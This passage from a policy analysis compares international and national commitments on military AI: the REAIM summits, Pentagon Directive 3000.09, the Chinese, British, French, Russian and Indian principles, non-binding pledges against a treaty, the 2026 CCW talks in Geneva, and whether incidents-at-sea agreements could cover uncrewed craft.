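The British and French votes seem at odds with both countries' 2022 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Britain had also co-hosted the Seoul summit. The resolution's wording may partly explain the votes. The Blueprint covers actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution, in the text printed by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), calls for human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems" themselves. A government could promise that a person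 will always decide on a launch and still want software to route messages or repair a failing network without human approval. Some governments may also have disliked the reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

The meeting under resolution 80/58, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The United States did not attend, although experts presented its use of Maven in Iran as an example. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for judgement and raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative rejected any binding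 measure. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do next.

Harjani observes that the summit texts identify specific points on which states agree, which neither the secretary-general's report nor the Geneva meeting has done. He sees a continuing role for REAIM on technical matters that are poorly suited to the General Assembly, such as how to test military AI. Nearly every state takes part in the UN process, but they have so far agreed on little beyond further discussion. The summits have produced more detailed agreement among fewer governments.

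The First Committee had both subjects before it again in autumn 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) was due to give it a written summary of the Geneva exchange, and resolution 80/23 had put nuclear command on its agenda. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows the Committee's support for action on autonomous weapons. It remains unclear whether the Committee also agreed on a next step for military AI more broadly, as Song had hoped.

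### A fourth summit

RSIS doubted in February 2026 that there would be another summit, but Kenya has since agreed to host one. Kenya's Ministry of Defence announced it for 7 and 8 April 2027 in Nairobi (*Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027*, 2026). By late October the dates had moved to 14 and 15 April, according to the ministry's *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said the meeting would focus on turning commitments into practice.

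As with the Political Declaration, it is hard to find a military that has yet bought, tested or used a system differently because of a REAIM text. The summits' visible results are mostly more meetings and guidance. Kenya's regional consultations in August 2025 brought in 17 African countries, some of which might otherwise have had little say. In A Coruña, UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, with Microsoft among the collaborators. UNIDIR credits REAIM with building global momentum, but it has advised every host so far, so it is not an independent judge.

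Harjani wants the Nairobi summit to stop making an outcome document its main aim. He suggests working groups that would write guidelines on particular problems, a permanent forum with industry and larger regional consultations. The Political Declaration's working groups are a discouraging precedent, but REAIM has already survived without American or Chinese support. Dropping the document would also mean losing the list of states that endorse it. Such lists are crude, but outsiders learned from them that the United States had changed its position.

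## How far do national principles agree?

International texts on military AI take effect only through the instructions each defence ministry gives its own staff. Several governments wrote their principles before the first summit on military AI. The United States adopted five principles in February 2020, and NATO adopted six in October 2021. China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN arms control conference in December 2021, and Britain published five principles in June 2022.

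France, Russia and India are harder to compare because their commitments are less detailed or more scattered. In 2019 France's defence minister named three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control and the permanent responsibility of commanders. *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student study for UNIDIR (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), finds that France does not clearly specify its standards for auditing, testing and oversight. In 2022 Russia published a concept for weapons that use AI, and its diplomats argue that each state should choose its own form of human control. In 2024 India launched a framework for judging whether its forces can trust an AI system, and a senior general has said that commanders remain responsible for lethal decisions.

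| | Lawfulness | Human responsibility | Testing | Traceability | Ability to switch off | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Staff remain responsible | Throughout a system's life | Auditable methods and data | Yes | Principles: all uses. Directive 3000.09: weapons only |
| NATO | Yes | Clear human responsibility | Throughout a system's life | Yes | Yes, as one possible step | All uses |
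| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, with defined means of control | Systems must be demonstrably reliable | Staff must understand systems and outputs | Not a separate principle | All uses |
| France | Yes | Commanders remain responsible | Standards unclear | Standards unclear | Implied by "control" | All uses |
| China | Yes | Humans bear final responsibility | Safety assessment, without detail | Not mentioned | Yes, at any time | All uses, but human control applies to weapons |
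| Russia | Yes, under existing law | Humans remain responsible | No detailed public standard | No detailed public standard | Left to each state | Weapons only |
| India | Not among the framework's principles | Commanders remain responsible | Yes, the framework's main subject | Transparency | Not among the framework's principles | All uses |

The table makes the Western agreement look more independent than it is. NATO adopted much of the American wording, including the requirement for well-defined uses, which also became Measure H of the Political Declaration. Britain and France accept NATO's principles as members, and those principles include most of the ones missing from the French row.

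### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most detailed of these rules and replaced a 2012 version. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also operate only within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and operators need clear procedures for deactivating them.

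Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, before development and again before fielding. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new reviews. For example, a software update that let an uncrewed boat control its own gun would normally need their approval.

The Pentagon's directive has wide exceptions. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines or any system that is not a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it doesn't bind the CIA and urged the Pentagon to limit waivers. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker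 questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

The presidential memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026) ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the directive's 2023 text is safer to compare with other countries' principles.

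### Judgement and control

The American directive uses the term "human judgement", while China, Britain and France use "human control". The difference matters most after launch. A commander might decide that any missile boat in a stretch of water will be hostile, and send an autonomous boat there for two hours. The commander has exercised judgement, even if jamming then cuts the link and nobody can recall the autonomous boat. Control, in the ordinary sense, would require that somebody could still stop it.

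Neither term has a settled meaning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer, is as ambiguous as the American one. US diplomats said in 2016 that they had deliberately left their phrase flexible because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable because a crew facing an incoming missile has seconds, while a staff planning an attack on a building usually has longer. But it is very hard to show that anyone has broken such a flexible standard.

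Just Security gives an example of how a judgement can become outdated. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the formation, but now the drones would have to identify which tanks in the area had belonged to it. The directive does not settle whether the drones may keep searching.

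"Control" can be just as permissive. In a 2022 working paper for the treaty talks, China listed the features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that nobody could stop the weapon once started. A weapon with an off switch could therefore fall outside the description, however little anyone supervised it. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, argues that the Chinese and American positions are "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit", which seems right as far as the wording goes.

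A bigger practical difference is when the duties apply. Directive 3000.09 mainly regulates design and approval. It requires a weapon to allow its operator to exercise judgement, but a general duty of care, the law of war and the rules of engagement govern the operator's conduct. India's framework also concentrates on evaluating the software. A military could therefore buy a well-designed system, use it carelessly and still meet most of its design duties. The French principles deal more with command, and the British ones call for human control throughout a system's life.

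### Accidents and advantage

The American and NATO principles are mostly meant to prevent accidents, such as unintended bias, unintended behaviour and attacks that no commander wanted. In its 2021 paper, China also covers accidents but begins with the balance of power. It asks states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage and to show restraint in research and development.

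China worries that a richer rival will use AI to lock in its lead, and better testing does not ease this worry. Testing might even make it worse, because a reliable American system threatens China more than an unreliable one. Qi describes the extreme case, in which AI helps the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces, and the weaker side fears that it must use them before they are destroyed.

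The two governments openly disagree on this point. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and the stated aim of the June memorandum is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. However, China shows little sign of restraint itself. Qi notes that President Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, and thinks both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their favour rather than preserve it.

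According to Grantland and colleagues, Indian planners see AI as a way to manage rivalry with China and Pakistan at the same time, and India opposes categorical bans on autonomous weapons because it wants to keep its options open.

### Three hundred targets a day

A decision-support system illustrates how much the principles leave open. Suppose it proposes 300 targets a day for ordinary aircraft and missiles to strike, and one officer approves each in ten seconds, which takes 50 minutes in total. An eight-hour shift would allow about a minute and a half for each target, so the number of targets alone does not explain why the approvals are so quick.

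Directive 3000.09 would barely restrict this practice. It does not cover the software, because the software is not a weapon. Some of the missiles would count as semi-autonomous weapons, which do not need senior review but may attack only targets that an operator has selected. The officer has selected the targets, even if only by pressing a button, but would still have to use "appropriate care".

The five American principles of 2020 do cover the software, and they require appropriate judgement and care. Critics could argue that ten seconds is too short. The Pentagon could answer that analysts had checked the list beforehand, and the principles set no minimum time. NATO's principles lead to the same result.

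The British principles would be the hardest to satisfy, because they require the relevant people to understand a system's outputs, and ten seconds is hardly enough to learn why the software picked a particular building. But the principles require only an "appropriate" understanding, so the ministry could argue that a general grasp of the software was enough.

The practice would meet the French principles on responsibility, since a named officer approved each strike, but France has not defined how much control is "sufficient". China's paper requires human control of weapons, and in this case people launch every weapon. Russia would decide for itself what control meant. Under India's framework, the test would be how reliable the software was rather than how fast the officer worked, and a commander would remain responsible. The practice could therefore satisfy all of these texts, or at least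 not clearly violate any of them. A critic would have a stronger argument under the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

Some American politicians have noticed the gap. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft law that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the same month. The draft law would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and to let operators supervise and stop them. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses.

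If those rules reached decision-support software, investigators could at least reconstruct what the officer saw. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what human judgement would look like. The bill lists features of the machine, which a hurried officer could leave unused.

### New meanings, more money

The Pentagon changed its definition of "Responsible AI" in January 2026. It had used the term for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon's new strategy applies the term to models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The 2020 principles formally remain in place, but a model whose terms of use ban some lawful military applications would not fit the new definition.

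According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of it. The Senate draft would write the existing review process into law, so the board could not waive it.

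China's principles changed less. The "human-centered military artificial intelligence" that Li Chijiang presented in A Coruña covers the same topics as the 2021 paper, including stricter management of riskier systems. China also promised to "maintain policy transparency" in the statement that Geopolitechs translated. But it has not published a review procedure comparable to the one in the American directive, so outsiders can't tell who in the Chinese forces must approve an autonomous weapon.

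Russia's principles seem to have done little to restrain it. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement.

Most of the new money is for building and buying systems. Britain has allocated more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and France plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by then. Britain also turned its principles into internal rules in November 2024, with a directive that requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI. Cole and Wilkinson still want mandatory testing and more openness about how the government carries out its policy.

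The best evidence on staffing comes from the United States, and it is poor. By February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The department had 378 reported uses of AI at the time. Its Responsible AI working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

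The Pentagon's 2022 plan for carrying out its AI principles had 64 tasks. By April 2026 the Pentagon had finished 35 of them, or 55 per cent, against a target of 76 per cent for the previous fiscal year, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Even the finished tasks are weak evidence of safety, because the Pentagon counted completed paperwork and had no measure of whether its systems had become more trustworthy.

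Six years after the department adopted its principles, GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four answered that no requirement for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and a project could still be tested well under some other rule.

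The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage, but it has moved faster on fielding weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would require that office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

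## Do non-binding commitments help or replace a treaty?

Many critics of the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits would prefer a treaty. Diplomats have discussed one on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, the United States opposed a binding agreement by 2019 and suggested a voluntary code of conduct in 2021. Its preference for non-binding commitments therefore predates its declaration.

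Supporters of non-binding commitments, or soft law, argue that governments can finish them sooner than a treaty, since no parliament has to ratify them, and can revise them as the technology changes. They also argue that major powers that would refuse a treaty will accept a non-binding text, and that in time the text may develop into a treaty or customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it.

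Opponents answer that a non-binding commitment offers no remedy for a breach and that a new government can drop it after an election. More seriously, they argue that it reduces pressure for binding rules, because a government under criticism can point to the promise it has already made.

### How an unenforceable promise can work

A non-binding declaration can still constrain soldiers if their government turns it into orders. INEW's *Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2024), a guide by a network of campaign groups, recommends that governments put a declaration's promises into training and rules of engagement and appoint an official to lead the work. Soldiers who break those rules can then face discipline at home, even though no foreign state can enforce the declaration.

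A military can also use contracts to carry out a non-binding commitment. If the navy with uncrewed boats in the strait has promised to test its steering software, it can demand test records from the company that writes the software and refuse payment without them. Allies that want to operate alongside the navy may copy its requirements.

Outsiders can also press a government to keep a public promise. They can quote its own words instead of arguing about what the rule should be. If they catch it breaking the promise, other states may trust its next one less. But this pressure depends on someone noticing the breach.

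### Anti-satellite tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The following April, the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. By the end of 2023, about three dozen states had made the same promise, including every EU member, and 155 countries had voted for a UN resolution calling on all states to do so.

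No state destroyed a satellite in a missile test in the three years after the American pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one satellite with a missile between 2007 and 2021, or roughly one every four years in total. At that rate, three years would pass without one by chance a little under half the time.

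None of the states that made the pledge after the United States had ever destroyed a satellite. China and Russia voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained. The United States also gave up little, because it kept its missile-defence interceptors and had no pressing need to repeat the kind of test it renounced.

One great advantage of the pledge is that everyone would notice a breach, because other countries' radars can track the debris. If a military skips the tests on its targeting software, outsiders have no comparable evidence to find.

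### Private military companies

The Montreux Document of 2008 restates the legal duties states already have regarding armed contractors and adds more than 70 good practices for hiring and supervising them. Switzerland and the Red Cross led the work, which grew out of concern about contractors in Iraq, where guards from the American company Blackwater had killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Seventeen states, including the United States and China, backed the document at the start, and nearly 60 now do.

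Its clearest result came through suppliers. Companies agreed a code of conduct in 2010, and in 2013 companies, governments and campaign groups set up an association in Geneva to monitor the companies' compliance. The Pentagon wrote a related industry standard into its security contracts, and the State Department made membership of the association a condition for its main contract for guards abroad. Companies that wanted these contracts then had a commercial reason to comply. Defence ministries could set similar conditions for AI suppliers.

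The Montreux Document had far less effect on private military companies whose clients did not care about its standards. Russia never joined, and its Wagner Group became notorious for abuses in Africa. Several Western governments that opposed a binding convention argued that Montreux was the better approach. In 2017 the UN Human Rights Council told a working group to draft a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", and the group had not produced a treaty by 2025.

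### Bombs and shells in towns

The November 2022 declaration on explosive weapons is the closest precedent for military AI, because it also concerns how armed forces plan and carry out attacks. The International Network on Explosive Weapons counts 83 endorsing states and calls the declaration the first formal international recognition that using these weapons in populated areas has severe humanitarian consequences. Endorsing states mainly promise to avoid civilian harm by "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from such use, but each military decides for itself what is appropriate.

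The results have been poor so far. Civilian casualties from explosive weapons rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, largely because of the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. Israel and Russia had not endorsed the declaration, so the increase is weak evidence about whether endorsing states kept their word. The United States had endorsed it, yet its forces hit the school in Minab in 2026. One strike does not show how a whole military behaves, and hitting a school by mistake differs from deciding to shell a town, but the declaration was meant to make such harm less likely.

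The declaration's effect is also hard to separate from what governments were already doing. The Pentagon published an ambitious plan to reduce civilian harm in August 2022, three months before it endorsed the declaration. In 2025 the next administration moved to close the offices that carried out the plan. A government can therefore undo the domestic measures that put a commitment into practice without renouncing the commitment itself.

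### Speed and revision

The Political Declaration took nine months to go from public draft to final text, compared with twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons. But non-binding commitments are not always quick. The explosive weapons declaration needed almost three years of consultations after more than a decade of advocacy. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines was faster because the negotiators went ahead without the governments that objected. Canada called for it in October 1996, and 122 states signed it in December 1997.

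The proposals for the CCW's next round of work also undercut the claim that voluntary commitments are faster to agree than a treaty. In a working paper of November 2026, the United States proposed to finish the first version of a voluntary text by the end of 2029, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty in 2027. Ratification could have taken up the time saved, since the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers took nearly three years to enter into force.

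The American paper also argues that a voluntary text is easier to revise. This is true, but the results have been mixed. The endorsing states have not revised the Political Declaration since 2023, because they stopped meeting. Each REAIM summit did produce a new text, but the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons was missing from the 2026 text. Treaties are slower to change. States took 16 years to amend the CCW's original protocol on landmines, which would be a very long time for rules on software.

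### Which powers join

| Text | Binding | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine ban treaty, 1997 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Montreux Document, 2008 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anti-satellite test pledge, 2022 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Explosive weapons declaration, 2022 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
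| REAIM's Pathways to Action, 2026 | No | No | No | No |

The United States readily joined non-binding commitments, at least until 2025. China and Russia have been much less willing to join them, although both accepted the UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace.

The only text in the table that all three accepted is a treaty, the laser protocol, which had 111 parties by May 2026. It banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war, so the protocol is a weak guide to autonomous weapons, which armies already use and expect to need. But it does show that major powers will accept binding rules when they give up little by doing so.

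### From promise to law

Non-binding commitments have become treaty law before. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space in 1963, and many of them became binding in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. None of the three newer precedents had led to a treaty by 2025.

Customary law is an even less likely outcome for the Political Declaration. Custom requires states to believe they have a legal duty, and the Declaration's American drafters stressed that it creates none. An endorsing state could test its AI carefully for 20 years and still say it had done so by choice.

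Voluntary texts can supply wording for a later treaty. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on "elements" for a future instrument, including limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and measures to guard against automation bias. The 2023 Political Declaration had already covered automation bias. The group may have taken the idea from elsewhere, but governments that had already accepted it in one text had less reason to oppose it in another.

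### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. They work by consensus, so one government can block a decision. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Instead, they told the expert group to write an instrument without prejudging its legal nature, according to 日本時事新聞, which cites the final document on the UN disarmament office's website. The group will meet for ten days a year from March 2027, and in 2028 it should recommend whether to make the instrument a binding protocol. This is a modest advance on the previous mandate, printed by UNODA (2025), under which the group was to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument".

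Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) disagreed and regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said delay puts civilians at risk.

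Consensus can turn a treaty proposal into something much softer, as it did on the last night of the conference. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes the closed negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By his account, supporters first gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

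### Has soft law relieved the pressure?

Support for a treaty grew while the voluntary texts multiplied. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a binding instrument, a slightly different measure, at 98 states by the middle of the November conference.

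However, a treaty in the CCW needs the consent of even its opponents, and an alternative may make it easier for them to refuse. Soft law was plainly competing with a treaty in the American working paper, which argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and offered a voluntary text in their place. Its five-year timetable would have occupied the expert group until the next review conference in 2031.

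Non-binding commitments probably did not decide the outcome of the U.N. talks on lethal AI weapons. The United States opposed a treaty years before it launched the Political Declaration, and Russia had endorsed neither the Declaration nor the Pathways when it blocked the word "negotiate". Russia's foreign ministry called restrictions on such weapons premature, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Russia would most likely have objected even without the voluntary texts.

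### Breach and withdrawal

Soft law is easy to abandon, as its opponents rightly argue. The United States never joined the mine ban treaty, but in 2014 President Obama promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. The Trump administration cancelled that policy in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022, so military planners could not rely on the promise for longer than a presidential term.

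States can leave treaties as well. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine ban treaty because they feared Russia. But they had to wait six months, and in most of these countries the parliament voted first, whereas the Trump administration let the Political Declaration lapse without an announcement.

A treaty's advantage in punishing breaches is smaller than its supporters sometimes suggest. The CCW has no court and no inspectors, so a new protocol would not by itself provide a way to establish whether a navy's boat had chosen its own target. It could still give national courts and military lawyers a firmer rule to apply, and a government accused of a breach could not reply that it had only made a political promise.

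### Where the two routes meet

A treaty and non-binding commitments work best together when they cover different things. The expert group's elements leave out systems where a person chooses the specific target and when to attack it. A treaty built on those elements would therefore not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer approves 300 a day. Whatever happens to the treaty, rules for decision-support software, testing and training will have to come from non-binding commitments, national rules or the existing law of war for some time.

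A treaty and a non-binding commitment can also work together when they cover different states. Løvold argues that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, as the states that banned mines did. The United States and Russia would presumably not join. Some of the powers that stayed out could then accept a weaker, voluntary standard, much as the United States rejected the treaty banning cluster munitions but endorsed the declaration on explosive weapons.

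Voluntary commitments and a treaty compete when governments negotiate both on the same subject in the same forum, as they will in Geneva from March 2027. While the legal form is still open, a government that fears a binding result has reason to weaken every sentence in case it becomes law. Supporters of a treaty have reason to resist even a good voluntary text, because accepting it might settle the question of legal form against them. A voluntary instrument in 2028 would be worth having if they remained free to negotiate a binding one elsewhere, but not if they had to stop pursuing a treaty to get it.

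## Could an incidents-at-sea agreement cover uncrewed systems?

The Geneva talks concern what autonomous weapons may do in war. Rival navies with uncrewed boats in the same strait have a more immediate problem, because their vessels meet in peacetime and one bad encounter could start fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with crewed ships in the 1960s and addressed it in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Russia later took over.

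### Collisions and rules

Soviet spy trawlers manoeuvred aggressively around American ships, both to harass them and to observe aircraft carriers up close. As the Soviet navy grew, its warships joined in. In 1967 some of them collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from a carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by another carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

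The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Soviet leaders apparently feared that their young, inexperienced officers might set off a confrontation between the superpowers, according to McKinney (2019), in a review of the book *Incidents at Sea*.

The agreement requires ships to follow the international collision regulations and to stay well clear of each other, especially when the other ship is launching aircraft. A ship that shadows another must not endanger it. Captains must use agreed signals when their ships manoeuvre close together. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine lights at the other ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side gives three to five days' notice of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated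 attacks to merchant ships.

The agreement needed no inspectors because the crew of the ship affected by a violation was always there to see it. A captain could photograph a gun pointed at his bridge, for example. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, the agreement also didn't limit the size or weapons of either fleet, so neither side had to count the other's ships or weapons.

### The yearly review

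Complaints went through naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations led by naval officers met once a year to review them. Before the first review, in 1973, the American admiral in charge told his team to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right (Winkler, 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy alleged eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The Navy considered postponing the May review, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review existed to handle such complaints. The delegation went to Moscow, though it declined most of the social invitations.

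In 1983 John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review meeting "and those practices stopped". According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the Americans in turn changed how their aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers. Later in 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment ended.

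Secrecy helped the reviews work. The US Navy stamped documents for the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and an American diplomat recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him. Winkler, who tells this story in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, doubts that a Chinese admiral would do the same today, when China and the US publish videos of each other's misbehaviour.

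### How good are the numbers?

Incidents are usually said to have fallen from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes this figure from an article by a retired admiral, and it is unclear what either of them counts as an incident. According to Bogart (2018), Winkler's book lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies combined. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have reached that total in under eight years. Either incidents kept falling steeply or the two counts use different definitions.

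Relations between the superpowers were also improving in 1972, so the fall cannot be attributed to the agreement alone. Nearly all the testimony is American. McKinney criticises Winkler's book for using almost no Russian sources. Without them, it is unclear whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were the worse offenders.

The cases in which a particular practice stopped after a complaint are better evidence than the totals, and they suggest that the agreement had a real but limited effect. Horowitz writes that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly", and Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues that it did not ease tension and merely changed the form of confrontation. But that change matters to a captain at sea, because most of the danger comes from the form the confrontation takes.

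### The weaker record with China

The United States and China have most of the same machinery, but it has worked less well.

| Arrangement | Parties | Main content | Uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia) | Detailed rules, attaché channel, yearly review | Leaves out uncrewed aircraft |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | United States, China | Yearly consultation, no detailed rules | No rules to apply to them |
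| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | 21 Pacific navies | Voluntary signals and rules of conduct | Mentions aircraft, leaves out vessels |
| Memorandum of 2014, with a 2015 annex | United States, China | Rules for meetings between ships and between aircraft | Appears to leave out vessels, unclear on aircraft |

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. According to *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010), the 1998 agreement seems to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. The more detailed texts of 2014 did not end the close calls. A Chinese warship nearly hit an American one in 2018, and another passed dangerously close to a US destroyer in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023.

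The problem is probably China's incentives, not the rules themselves. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) argues that China selectively breaks the rules to discourage American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States considers these patrols lawful, while China regards them as hostile. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was increasing its own surveillance of American forces and wanted to protect it. Moscow was also more worried about escalation than Beijing, which tends to see the risk as manageable.

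China has also repeatedly broken off military contacts to protest against American actions, usually over Taiwan. The US-Soviet reviews were late only once, in 1985, when the United States postponed one by six months after a Soviet sentry killed a US officer in East Germany.

### Two drones

On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. By the American account, they dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone until one of them struck it, and it crashed. Russia denied any contact. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) argues that this behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as "manned", so it did not cover the Reaper.

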